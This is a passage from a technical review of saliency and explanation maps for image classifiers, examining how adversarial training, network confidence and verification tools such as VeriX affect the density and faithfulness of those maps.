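The tuning makes the maps unsuitable for comparing density, though it makes sense if the aim is to get the best map from each network. Meaningful Perturbation ran for 10 steps on the adversarially trained networks and for 400 or 500 on the ordinary ones, so a difference in density could come from the length of the search. For ten of the twelve networks, Extremal Perturbations combined masks covering 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the image, so the density of those maps was largely fixed in advance.

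Neither localisation score measures density. The pointing game uses only one pixel of the map. Box overlap depends on how far the map extends, but a denser map scores better only while the box around it is smaller than the object's box.

The results also depend on which images are used. On 2,000 random photographs, including ones that the networks misclassified, perturbation methods did better on ordinary networks. RISE averaged 87% in the pointing game on these networks and 77% on adversarially trained ones. A likely reason is that adversarially trained networks misclassify more images, and a map for a wrong label is less likely to highlight the object. A researcher who did not filter out misclassified images could mistake this difference in accuracy for an effect of robustness on the maps.

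Both scores also assume that a network recognises an object from the object's own pixels. A network might instead identify a baseball bat from the player and the glove, and a faithful map would then miss the box around the bat. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, avoided this assumption by using artificial pictures whose labels follow a known rule. Each picture shows some combination of a letter and two white boxes on a black background. In one task, the correct label is 1 only if both boxes are present. They confirmed on new pictures that the network had learned the rule, so they knew which objects a correct map should mark.

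Adversarial training made plain and averaged gradient maps more accurate when the rule depended on a single object. Every method did worse when the rule depended on several objects, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. This supports the gradient result of Nourelahi and colleagues for simple cases. Kim and colleagues did not test any method that hides parts of the image, so their study does not check the perturbation results.

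### Confidence and the insertion and deletion scores

Ordinary networks scored better on insertion, and adversarially trained networks scored better on deletion. This held for gradient-based, perturbation-based and Grad-CAM-type methods.

Because both scores are areas under a curve of confidence, a less confident network tends to score lower on each, which is better for deletion but worse for insertion. Suppose a map has a deletion score of 0.225 and an insertion score of 0.69 on one network. On a second network that responds in the same way but with 0.6 times the confidence throughout, the same map has a deletion score of 0.135, which looks much better, and an insertion score of 0.41, which looks much worse.

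The ResNet-50 results follow this pattern. The last two columns show each score divided by the network's average confidence on the same images, which was 0.89 for the ordinary network and 0.56 for the adversarially trained one.

| Method and score | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Ordinary, divided by confidence | Adversarially trained, divided by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, insertion | 0.819 | 0.469 | 0.920 | 0.838 |
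| RISE, deletion | 0.108 | 0.050 | 0.121 | 0.089 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, insertion | 0.738 | 0.517 | 0.829 | 0.923 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, deletion | 0.125 | 0.087 | 0.140 | 0.155 |
| Extremal Perturbations, insertion | 0.809 | 0.481 | 0.909 | 0.859 |
| Extremal Perturbations, deletion | 0.122 | 0.057 | 0.137 | 0.102 |

Dividing one average by another shrinks the ordinary network's lead on insertion from 43% to 9% for RISE, and reverses both comparisons for Meaningful Perturbation. This correction is crude, but it is enough to show that most of the insertion gap has little to do with the maps.

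Nourelahi and colleagues reached the same conclusion from correlations. Across networks, the rank correlation between average confidence and average deletion score was 0.88. Insertion and deletion scores had a correlation of 0.86, so a map that did well on one usually did badly on the other. The two versions of GoogLeNet produced nearly the same map for a photograph of a pay phone, yet the insertion score was better for the ordinary version and the deletion score was better for the adversarially trained one. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using these scores to compare networks that differ in confidence.

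The bias could be mistaken for a link between maps and robustness. In all five pairs, the robust network had the better deletion score and the ordinary network had the better insertion score. A researcher who measured only deletion might conclude that robust networks have more faithful maps, while one who measured only insertion would conclude the opposite.

The two AdvProp networks help separate confidence from robustness. They are as confident as the ordinary ResNet-50 (0.90 and 0.91), but their accuracy under attack was 74% and 69%. With RISE, their insertion scores were 0.85 and 0.84 and their deletion scores 0.12 and 0.11, almost the same as the ordinary network's. As expected, the scores tracked confidence rather than robustness. I trust the robustness figures less because they are about twice those of the network trained only on adversarial images and suspiciously close to the accuracy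 on clean images.

The bias also affects methods that define an explanation by a fixed level of confidence. If a set of pixels must produce 90% confidence to count as sufficient, a network that averages 56% on full images will often have no sufficient set.

Su and colleagues had a similar problem when they measured robustness itself. One version of their attack required the wrong class to lead by a fixed number of points before the softmax. With a required lead of 40, the attack almost never succeeded on one small MobileNet, because that network's scores covered a different range. Measured by the size of the change needed, the same network was among the easiest to fool.

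### Measured robustness of the four networks

The attack by Nourelahi and colleagues reduced the accuracy of every ordinary network they tested to below 1%. They did not attack VGG-16. ResNet-50 was more accurate than AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but by less than 0.3 percentage points, so the attack was too strong to rank them. Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's accuracy under the attack from 0.35% to 36%, a far larger change than any difference between the ordinary architectures.

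Measuring the smallest change that fools a network avoids this floor. Su and colleagues ranked AlexNet first on this measure. They also listed the networks that no other network beat on both accuracy and robustness. The list included AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, but not GoogLeNet or the later ResNet-50. If the list is exact, ResNet-50 was less robust than VGG-16, and GoogLeNet was less robust than VGG-19.

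AlexNet ranks first and the VGG networks come next, ahead of ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. VGG's lead over GoogLeNet fits the conjecture, but AlexNet's first place and ResNet-50's low rank do not. The pattern held when Su and colleagues used only the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, so it doesn't come from testing the networks on different images.

The ranking of networks by corruption robustness depends on whether the measure accounts for accuracy on clean images. The per-corruption figures in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* imply that corruption raises average error from 43.5% to about 79% for AlexNet, from 27.6% to about 70% for VGG-19, and from 23.9% to about 61% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 has the lowest error on corrupted images, but AlexNet's error rises the least, by 35 percentage points, compared with 37 for ResNet-50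 and 43 for VGG-19.

The same benchmark measures how often a network's label changes between neighbouring frames of a slowly changing picture. When a photograph slides sideways one pixel at a time, AlexNet changes its label at 11% of the steps, compared with about 5% for VGG-19 and ResNet-50. The networks with denser maps do better on this measure, which doesn't depend directly on whether the label is right.

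*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) adds results for ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them. All the networks do very badly on it, and this selection puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage.

| Measure | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVis maps, judged by eye | sparser | sparser | denser | denser |
| Accuracy under the seven-step attack | 0.18% | 0.08% | – | 0.35% |
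| Error on corrupted images, AlexNet = 100 | 100 | – | 88.9 (VGG-19) | 76.7 |
| Error added by corruption, AlexNet = 100 | 100 | – | 122.9 (VGG-19) | 105.0 |
| Label changes between frames, AlexNet = 100 | 100 | – | 66.9 (VGG-19) | 58.0 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-A | 1.77% | – | 2.63% (VGG-16) | 2.17% |

Both networks with denser maps did better than AlexNet on three of these measures: total error on corrupted images, label changes and ImageNet-A. AlexNet is also by far the least accurate of the four networks, so accuracy could explain all three results. GoogLeNet would be a better test of whether map density is related to robustness, because its accuracy is within two points of VGG-16's but its maps looked sparser. However, the corruption benchmark has no figures for GoogLeNet.

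Such a test could be informative because accuracy doesn't fully determine corruption robustness. DenseNet-121 makes slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images, but corruption adds fewer errors to its total. On a scale where AlexNet scores 100, the increase is 92.8 for DenseNet-121 and 105.0 for ResNet-50.

No single ranking represents robustness in general. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found a correlation of 0.65 between adversarial and corruption robustness in a limited pool of models chosen to resemble an earlier study's, but no significant correlation (p = 0.84) across its full, much more varied collection.

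Newer adversarially trained networks would allow a cleaner comparison, because a smaller gap in accuracy from ordinary networks would leave fewer other possible causes for a difference between the maps. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Nourelahi and colleagues reached only 56% accuracy on clean images, 20 points below its ordinary version. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a ResNet-101 with 71.0% accuracy on clean images, and 46.5% and 42.2% under two attacks limited to 4/255.

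The same list includes an adversarially trained vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with 74.7% accuracy on clean images and 52.2% and 49.7% under attack. It had a longer training schedule and stronger data augmentation than ResNet-101, so its lead over that network is not due to architecture alone.

### Density and stability on eight newer networks

Unlike Nourelahi and colleagues, Nishankar and colleagues measured the density of maps directly. Their August 2026 benchmark covers 13 explanation methods and eight networks. Only ResNet-50 is purely convolutional. MobileViT mixes convolutions with attention, and the other six are transformers.

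The table gives their Gini-style index, where higher means sparser, and a measure of instability, where lower means more stable. Instability is based on how much a map changes across three slightly altered copies of each image.

| Network | Sliding square: index | RISE: index | LIME: index | Sliding square: instability | RISE: instability | LIME: instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.760 | 0.938 | 0.327 | 1.312 |
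| ViT-B/16 | 0.476 | 0.023 | 0.870 | 0.995 | 0.186 | 1.677 |
| Swin-B | 0.366 | 0.022 | 0.864 | 1.449 | 0.273 | 1.896 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.430 | 0.023 | 0.818 | 0.883 | 0.280 | 1.787 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.392 | 0.024 | 0.895 | 1.073 | 0.325 | 3.179 |
| MobileViT | 0.498 | 0.036 | 0.781 | 1.019 | 0.444 | 1.501 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.481 | 0.033 | 0.775 | 0.709 | 0.266 | 1.266 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.479 | 0.030 | 0.811 | 0.953 | 0.220 | 1.629 |

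With LIME, the networks with denser maps also have more stable maps, and the rank correlation between the index and instability is 0.90. The correlation is 0.53 with RISE and −0.52 with the sliding square, where the networks with sparser maps tend to have more stable ones. With only eight networks, chance could easily produce the last two figures. The benchmark does not test whether the predicted labels survive the same changes, so even the LIME result concerns only the stability of the maps.

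RISE had the best average rank for stability of the eleven methods that work on every network, and LIME was significantly worse. RISE's maps are almost flat, so there may be little in them to change. Nishankar and colleagues make a similar point about a transformer-specific method that was very stable but gave diffuse maps that located objects poorly.

The networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, and Nishankar and colleagues say that their design can't separate the effects of architecture from those of size. They also found that the ranking of explanation methods carried over only weakly between networks. In the pointing game, the average rank correlation between two networks was 0.35, where 1 means the same order.

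None of the eight networks has an adversarially trained counterpart in the benchmark. Applying the same index to the five network pairs from Nourelahi and colleagues, with identical mask settings within each pair, would directly test whether adversarial robustness changes the density of perturbation maps.

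## Why adversarial training makes gradient maps sparse

Theory and measurement mostly indicate that networks trained to resist faint changes to every pixel have sparser gradient maps. This contrasts with Wagner and colleagues' suggestion that denser maps could indicate a more robust network. The reason for the sparsity is easiest to see in a linear classifier.

### The linear case

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, computes a score $w \cdot x$ and predicts its sign. Its margin, $y\,(w \cdot x)$, is positive when the prediction is right. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ does the most damage by shifting every pixel against the sign of its weight. The shift at pixel $i$ costs $\varepsilon |w_i|$, so the worst margin is

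$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\, w \cdot (x + \delta) = y\,(w \cdot x) - \varepsilon \|w\|_1 .$$

The classifier with 150,528 weights of 0.01 or −0.01 has a weight L1 norm of about 1,505, so changing each input value by one brightness step (1/255) moved its score by 5.9.

In adversarial training, the attack lowers the margin by $\varepsilon$ for each unit of weight. Suppose an image has one pixel that strongly predicts the label, with an average value of $y$, and 99 that weakly predict it, with an average value of $0.05y$. A classifier with a weight of 1 on every pixel has an average margin of 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attack subtracts 100 × 0.1 = 10, leaving −4.05. A classifier that uses only the strong pixel starts with a margin of 1 and keeps 0.9 under attack. Each unit of weight on a weak pixel adds 0.05 to the margin, but the attack subtracts 0.1,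 so adversarial training drops these pixels, while in ordinary training they still raise the margin.

Training has to move weight from weak pixels to strong ones, because dividing all the weights by ten would shrink the margin as much as the penalty. The L1 penalty also pulls on each weight with the same force however small the weight is, so it can push weights all the way to zero, whereas the pull of a penalty on squared weights fades as the weights shrink. Since the gradient map of a linear classifier is its list of weights, the map becomes sparse too.

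### From one-layer networks to image classifiers

Chalasani and colleagues proved a version of this for one-layer networks, such as logistic regression. They considered a single training step on a randomly drawn, attacked example. For a group $S$ of pixels, let $a_S$ measure how strongly the pixels predict the label in the direction of their current weights. On average, the group's weights then change by at most

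$$\bar g\,(a_S - \varepsilon),$$

where a positive value means growth away from zero, and $\bar g$ is a non-negative factor that is large while the network makes many errors. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, weights on pixels of strength 0.05 shrink at a rate of at least $0.05\,\bar g$. If the weights have the wrong sign, so that $a_S = -0.05$, they shrink at $0.15\,\bar g$ or faster.

The theorem describes one step of training, not the final network. It also assumes that the pixels in the group are independent of all other pixels once the label is known, which is rarely true of neighbouring pixels in a photograph.

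Chalasani and colleagues used integrated gradients, which multiply each pixel's difference from a reference image by its average gradient along the path between the two images. They compared adversarial training with a more obvious way to get sparse maps, adding an L1 penalty on the weights to ordinary training. The table shows how much each method raised the Gini index (higher means sparser) and lowered accuracy on unaltered data, compared with an ordinary network.

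| Data | Gini gain, adversarial training | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, L1 penalty | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom (table of traits) | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase (table of email statistics) | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

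Chalasani and colleagues trained one-layer networks on the two tabular datasets, and the L1 penalty and adversarial training worked about equally well, as the linear theory predicts. They trained deep networks on the images, and there the L1 penalty was far less effective than adversarial training. So in a deep network, sparse maps don't simply follow from sparse weights, and the linear argument needs an extension.

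In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured both robustness and sparsity. For each dataset, they averaged the Gini index over 1,000 images that all their networks classified correctly. ImageNette is a set of ten easily separated ImageNet classes.

| Data and training | Gini, gradient map | Gini, integrated gradients | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
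| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 0.54 | 0.77 | 89.9% | 9.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 0.74 | 0.83 | 79.9% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.49 | 0.61 | 90.9% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.68 | 0.71 | 80.5% | 54.3% |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 0.51 | 0.63 | 96.3% | 1.6% |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 0.53 | 0.66 | 70.8% | 12.2% |

The maps became sparser in every case, but only slightly on ImageNette, the dataset closest to the photographs in Wagner and colleagues' comparison. Robustness also rose least on ImageNette. Bhusal and colleagues trained the ImageNette network against changes of at most 1/255 (one brightness step), compared with 0.1 (about 25 steps) for the other two, so the small gain in sparsity may be due more to weaker adversarial training than to larger images.

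### A limit theorem for two-layer networks

The October 2026 paper by Lunk and colleagues extends the theory to networks with one hidden layer, whose output $f$ is not linear in the pixels. If $\varepsilon$ is small, $f$ is nearly linear over the perturbations the attacker can make, so the attacker can change the output by at most about $\varepsilon \|\nabla f(x)\|_1$. The linear calculation then applies at each image separately, with the gradient in place of the weights.

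The proof concerns a training objective that combines the ordinary loss, a penalty for how far an attack can push the output towards the wrong class, and weight decay, a standard penalty on squared weights. Lunk and colleagues let the number of training images and hidden units grow without limit while the attack size $\varepsilon$ and the strength of weight decay $\lambda$ shrink to zero. The attack size has to shrink slowly enough to stay above the sampling error. With $n$ images and $n$ hidden units, for example, $\varepsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$ works, which gives 0.01 for a million images.

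In this limit, the best networks approach (along a subsequence) a classifier with the lowest achievable expected loss. Many classifiers may share that loss, and the limit is one that minimises

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B} .$$

The first term is the average L1 norm of the gradient over the data $\mu$. In the second, $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures how large the weights must be to express $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limit of $\lambda/\varepsilon$. For a linear classifier, the sum reduces to $\|w\|_1 + \alpha\|w\|_2$. Adversarial training therefore selects a classifier with small and preferably sparse gradients from among equally accurate ones.

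Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with points in a square. In the middle of the square, both labels are equally likely, so the data don't determine where the boundary between the classes should run. Ordinary training produced a jagged boundary there, while adversarial training produced one mostly parallel to the axes. Where the boundary is vertical, only the horizontal coordinate affects the label, so the gradient has a single non-zero entry.

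The theorem's setting is far from that of an ImageNet classifier. It assumes a two-layer network, two classes, and data with positive density over the whole input region, whereas photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Its training objective matches standard adversarial training exactly only for certain loss functions, though the two gave similar results in experiments. The theorem also applies only as the attack size $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, so it doesn't predict how sparsity changes as $\varepsilon$ grows.

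The experiments fill some of these gaps. Lunk and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden units to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after standard adversarial training, and 0.22 with the theorem's objective. They then tested ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, with five training runs per setting, and pretrained ResNet-50s on ImageNet. For both, adversarial training lowered the L1 norm of the gradients, and both Hoyer sparsity and the share of values below a fixed threshold rose with the size of the attack used in training. On CIFAR-10, even training against weak attacks, which barely reduced accuracy, produced sparser gradients.

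Hoyer sparsity is the most convincing of these three measures because it alone ignores the overall size of the gradient. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) shows for several architectures that robust networks have much smaller gradients. The rise in Hoyer sparsity means that the pattern changed too. "Sparse" is used loosely here, since most of the ResNet-50's gradient values were very close to zero after adversarial training but very few were exactly zero.

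### Attacks with other limits

The L1 norm appears in these results because the attacker may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. If the attack is instead limited by the Euclidean length of the change, the penalty is the Euclidean norm of the gradient, $\|\nabla f\|_2$. If the limit is the total change summed over all pixels, the penalty is the largest gradient magnitude at any single pixel, because the attacker does best by changing only the most sensitive pixel. Lunk and colleagues' theorem covers any such norm.

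A two-pixel image with values 3 and 4 shows how much this matters. For each of three linear classifiers, the table gives the smallest change to the image that brings the score to zero, measured in three ways. A larger number means a more robust classifier.

| Weights | Largest change to any pixel | Euclidean length of the change | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (sparse) | **4.0** | 4.0 | 4.0 |
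| 3 and 4 (a copy of the image) | 3.6 | **5.0** | 6.3 |
| 1 and 1 (even) | 3.5 | 4.9 | **7.0** |

The sparse classifier is the most robust when the attacker makes faint changes everywhere. But if the attacker can concentrate the change on one pixel, the order reverses and the classifier with the densest map does best. Hiding part of an image is also a concentrated change, so for that kind of robustness even the linear theory gives some support to Wagner and colleagues' suggestion.

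In Lunk and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, training against attacks of limited Euclidean length affected robustness, but Hoyer sparsity barely changed and fell somewhat as the attacks grew. In the square, the boundary ran diagonally, so both coordinates mattered. Networks can therefore gain adversarial robustness without sparser gradient maps. Nourelahi and colleagues measured robustness against attacks of limited Euclidean length. If their networks were also trained against such attacks, the theory gives no reason to expect sparser maps.

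Designers can also choose the form of the penalty. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) varied it in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* to obtain gradient maps that were sparse, sparse in groups of pixels, or closer to where people look. The density of a robust network's map therefore depends partly on which penalty its designers chose.

### Maps that resemble the image

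In the Euclidean column of the table, the best weights are a copy of the image. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, used this to explain why the gradient maps of robust networks often look like the picture. They define the alignment between an image and its gradient map as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2} .$$

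For a linear classifier with no constant term, this equals the Euclidean distance from the image to the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. This distance is largest when the map is proportional to the image.

Etmann and colleagues tested whether this holds for real networks by training them with penalties of different strengths on the squared gradient of the loss. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, had already found that penalizing gradients improves robustness without training on attacked images. Across seven ResNet-50s fine-tuned on ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary. Across 16 networks for handwritten digits, it rose at first and then levelled off.

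The link between robustness and alignment is much weaker for individual images. In a network trained on digits, images further from the decision boundary had better-aligned maps, but on ImageNet, Etmann and colleagues saw no correlation between distance and alignment. More robust ImageNet networks have better-aligned maps on average, but the alignment of a single map is little help in predicting how easily an attacker could change that image's label.

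They trace the weakness to how far each network departs from a linear one. The score of a network with the usual ReLU layers (which set negative values to zero) is $x \cdot \nabla f(x)$ plus a contribution from its biases, the constants added in each layer. Alignment reflects only the gradient term. The map also shows the gradient of the winning class alone, while the distance to the boundary depends on the difference between the winning class and its closest rival. On ImageNet, the gradient term grew from about 40% of that score difference to almost all of it as the penalty increased, so the networks became more like linear ones. In the digit networks, its share fell below half at about the point where alignment levelled off.

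Alignment also differs from sparsity. A map that copies its input is sparse if the input is a digit on a black background and dense if it is a photograph of a forest.

### The size of a mask and nearby images

A theorem by Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, does concern masks, and it seems to link small masks with robustness. Their method, RelEx, optimises a mask $m$ so that the masked image $m \cdot x$ keeps its class, averaged over 100 noisy copies of the image. Let $r$ be the distance the image can move before the masked version loses its class. Under a quadratic approximation of the loss, they show that

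$$r \ge \frac{c}{\|m\|_1} \cdot \frac{2}{\|g(x') - g(x)\| + 2\|g(x)\|} ,$$

where $c$ is how far the loss is below the level at which the label changes, $g$ is the gradient with respect to the masked image, and $x'$ is the shifted image. All else being equal, a mask with a smaller L1 norm has a larger guaranteed distance, because it blocks changes to the pixels it hides.

This guarantee applies only to the explanation, because the mask doesn't change the network, which still makes its actual prediction from the full image. In Lim and colleagues' main experiment, the explanations were robust even though the network was easy to fool. They attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and then computed RelEx masks for the attacked images. The network assigned the masked images their original classes at every attack strength, and the masks became smaller as the attacks became stronger.

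Even for the explanation, the L1 norm matters partly because the proof uses a loose limit. Masking multiplies the length of a change by at most the mask's largest value, which is at most 1, but the proof uses the sum of all mask values as the limit. For a mask of ones and zeros that keeps 15,000 values, this makes the guaranteed distance 15,000 times shorter than necessary. With the tighter limit, the size of such a mask affects the guarantee only through $c$ and $g$.

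Some of the evidence for the recovered classes may also be adversarial. RelEx searches for a mask, with a separate value for each pixel, that supports a chosen class. Lim and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10 pictures from one class and obtained masks that gave close to 100% confidence for each of the ten classes. They interpret this as showing that the pictures contained evidence for all ten. But a search that finds strong support for every class may be creating some of it, as the unfiltered search did in Wagner and colleagues' tests.

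### Why the result may not carry over to masks

For a linear classifier, a sparse gradient means that only a few pixels affect the score when masked. Replacing pixel $i$ with its reference value $r_i$ lowers the score by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is zero when $w_i = 0$.

A deep network's output can depend on a pixel even when small changes to that pixel have no effect. Suppose ten pixels each have a value of 1, the class score is the smaller of their sum and 1, and the network keeps its label as long as the score is above 0.5. The sum is 10, so small changes don't affect the score, and the gradient is zero at every pixel. But a deletion mask has to remove all ten pixels to change the label. This network withstands both small changes and the loss of any nine pixels, and it has an empty gradient map and a dense deletion mask. Adversarial training could therefore make gradient maps sparser while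 making deletion masks denser, so the theory doesn't refute Wagner and colleagues' suggestion about masks.

Adversarial training also controls the network's behaviour only near its training images, often within a few brightness steps. A mask search moves much further away, to images that are half grey or blurred, where the gradients may look different. Integrated gradients give a hint of what happens there, because they average gradients along the path from the image to a black reference. In Bhusal and colleagues' tests, adversarial training still made integrated gradients sparser, but the gain was 0.06 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.10 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.20 and 0.19 for plain gradients. Part of the difference may arise because the integrated gradients were sparser to begin with.

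We lack direct measurements of whether adversarial training makes masks sparser. Chalasani and colleagues tested integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, a method that passes each pixel's contribution back through the layers. Lunk and colleagues tested plain gradients. Bhusal and colleagues list perturbation-based methods such as LIME among the cases they left open. A mask also depends on its sparsity weight, smoothing and reference image, and on the network's confidence, which adversarial training lowers. Any of these could outweigh the effect of a sparser gradient.

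### Sparse maps on fragile networks

Even for gradient maps, sparsity isn't necessarily a sign of robustness, although robust training causes it. A linear classifier that relies on a single pixel has the sparsest possible map. If that pixel's value is 0.02, lowering it by 0.02 brings the score to zero.

Sparsity can also differ more between datasets than between ordinary and adversarial training. In Bhusal and colleagues' results, the ordinary Fashion-MNIST network had sparser integrated-gradient maps than the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a Gini index of 0.77 against 0.71. Yet its accuracy under attack was 9.5%, compared with 54.3% for the CIFAR-10 network. Architectures also differ in strides, normalisation and confidence, all of which can affect a gradient map. A sparser map is therefore reasonable evidence of robustness only when comparing two versions of the same network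 on the same images, and only if the attacks used in training limited the change to each pixel.

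## Explanation sizes proved by verification tools

A perturbation mask tests only one replacement for the hidden pixels, such as grey or blur. A verification tool can prove that no change within a given limit alters the label. It translates the network into a set of constraints, then searches for either an allowed input with a different label or a proof that none exists.

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, use such a tool to find verified explanations. A verified explanation is a set of pixels $A$ that protects the label as long as their values stay fixed, even if every other pixel changes by up to $\varepsilon$:

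$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{whenever} \quad x'_i = x_i \text{ for } i \in A \ \text{ and } \ |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for } i \notin A .$$

The pixels outside $A$ are free. If the network is robust at $\varepsilon$ on the whole image, all pixels are free and the explanation is empty. This definition therefore links small explanations to adversarial robustness.

### Freeing pixels one at a time

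VeriX begins with every pixel fixed. For each pixel in turn, it uses the solver to check whether the label could change if this pixel and all those already freed varied by up to $\varepsilon$. If the label could not change, VeriX frees the pixel. Otherwise the pixel stays in the explanation.

In an example image with four pixels, the winning class leads by 6.5 points. Changes of up to $\varepsilon$ in pixels 1, 2, 3 and 4 can reduce the lead by at most 1, 2, 3 and 5 points respectively, and the reductions add together when several pixels change.

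| Pixel tested | Largest possible loss | Can the label change? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | free |
| 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | no | free |
| 3 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | no | free |
| 4 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 5 = 11 | yes | keep fixed |

The explanation is pixel 4 alone. In the reverse order, VeriX frees pixel 4, keeps pixels 3 and 2, and frees pixel 1, so the explanation is pixels 2 and 3. Both explanations are minimal because neither can lose a pixel, but the second is twice as large.

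In a real network the losses don't simply add up, because ReLU units switch on and off as the input changes, and the solver, Marabou, has to account for the possible combinations of these states. To keep explanations small, VeriX first tests the pixels that affect the network's confidence least when set to zero or inverted. On MNIST digits, with $\varepsilon$ at 5% of the brightness range, this order left an average of 180.6 of the 784 pixels fixed, compared with 294.2 for a random order.

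Explanation size also depends on the solver. DeepPoly, a faster tool, can't always determine whether the label is safe, and VeriX has to keep every pixel for which it gets no answer. With DeepPoly, the average explanation for the same network grew from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels. Explanations for two networks could therefore differ in density only because one network is harder to analyse.

Verified explanations avoid a problem with optimised masks, which can change with the scale of a network's scores. Tripling the scores changes no labels, so an exact solver frees the same pixels if it tests them in the same order.

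### After adversarial training

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, present VeriX+, a faster version of VeriX, and use it to compare an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one. Both networks classify MNIST digits and have two hidden layers of ten units each, with no convolutions. The table gives explanation sizes in pixels at $\varepsilon = 5\%$, each averaged over 300 images. The attacked images came from an attack on a third network.

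| Images and predictions | Ordinary: size | Ordinary: empty explanations | Adversarially trained: size | Adversarially trained: empty explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct | 177.20 | 4% | 128.22 | 52.3% |
| Unaltered, wrong | 398.85 | 0.3% | 311.14 | 2% |
| Attacked, correct | 466.30 | 0% | 298.57 | 6.7% |
| Attacked, wrong | 562.07 | 0% | 536.41 | 0.3% |

On unaltered, correctly classified images, the adversarially trained network's explanations were 27.64% smaller. This understates the difference because the averages leave out images with empty explanations, which are more than half of the adversarially trained network's images and the ones on which it is most robust. If empty explanations count as zero pixels, the averages become about 170 and 61, making the adversarially trained network's explanations 64% smaller.

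Explanations could shrink after adversarial training even if the network relies on the same pixels in the same proportions. Suppose training halves the effect of every pixel in the four-pixel example. The largest possible loss is then 5.5 points, less than the lead of 6.5, so the explanation is empty. Wu and colleagues suggest that the adversarially trained network has learned to rely on fewer, more essential pixels, which may be true, but smaller explanations are not enough to show it.

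The result is therefore closer to a second measurement of adversarial robustness than to independent evidence that robust networks have sparse maps. It is consistent with the sparser gradient maps that adversarial training produces. The comparison includes only one network of each kind, so some of the difference could also come from variation between training runs.

How closely verified explanations relate to masks depends on $\varepsilon$. At 5%, each free pixel can change by about 13 brightness steps out of 255, which is usually far too little to grey it out. At 100%, a free pixel can take any value, so a verified explanation would be a preservation set for every possible reference image. For one handwritten zero, VeriX could free every pixel at 1%, but the free region shrank as $\varepsilon$ rose from 5% to 100%. Which of two networks has the smaller explanations could also change with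 $\varepsilon$, and VeriX+ compared the ordinary and adversarially trained networks only at 5%.

### Larger explanations for wrong predictions

Both networks had much larger explanations when they were wrong. Wu and colleagues tested whether explanation size could help detect errors, using 500 correctly and 500 wrongly classified images per dataset. A simple classifier that used explanation size and the network's confidence recognised wrong predictions with 82% accuracy on digits and 73% on traffic signs, where guessing would give 50%. Size alone was roughly as useful as confidence alone.

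Explanation size worked better for recognising images from outside the dataset. For a small convolutional network trained on digits, a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 picture had a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit about 93% of the time. For traffic signs, the figure was 98%.

Narrow leads probably explain part of the pattern. If the lead in the four-pixel example is 2.5 points instead of 6.5, VeriX can free only pixel 1, and the explanation grows from one pixel to three. Wrong predictions often have narrow leads, so a large explanation may partly reflect low confidence. Kelly and colleagues' preservation sets showed the same pattern, but Carter and colleagues' sets did not.

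### Figures for convolutional networks

VeriX+ also produced explanations for three small convolutional networks, each with two four-channel convolutional layers. The averages cover the first 100 test images of each dataset, again excluding empty explanations.

| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Pixels per image | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5% | 784 | 179.5 | 100.8 |
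| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 1% | 1,024 | 333.6 | 355.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 1,024 | 465.8 | 553.5 |

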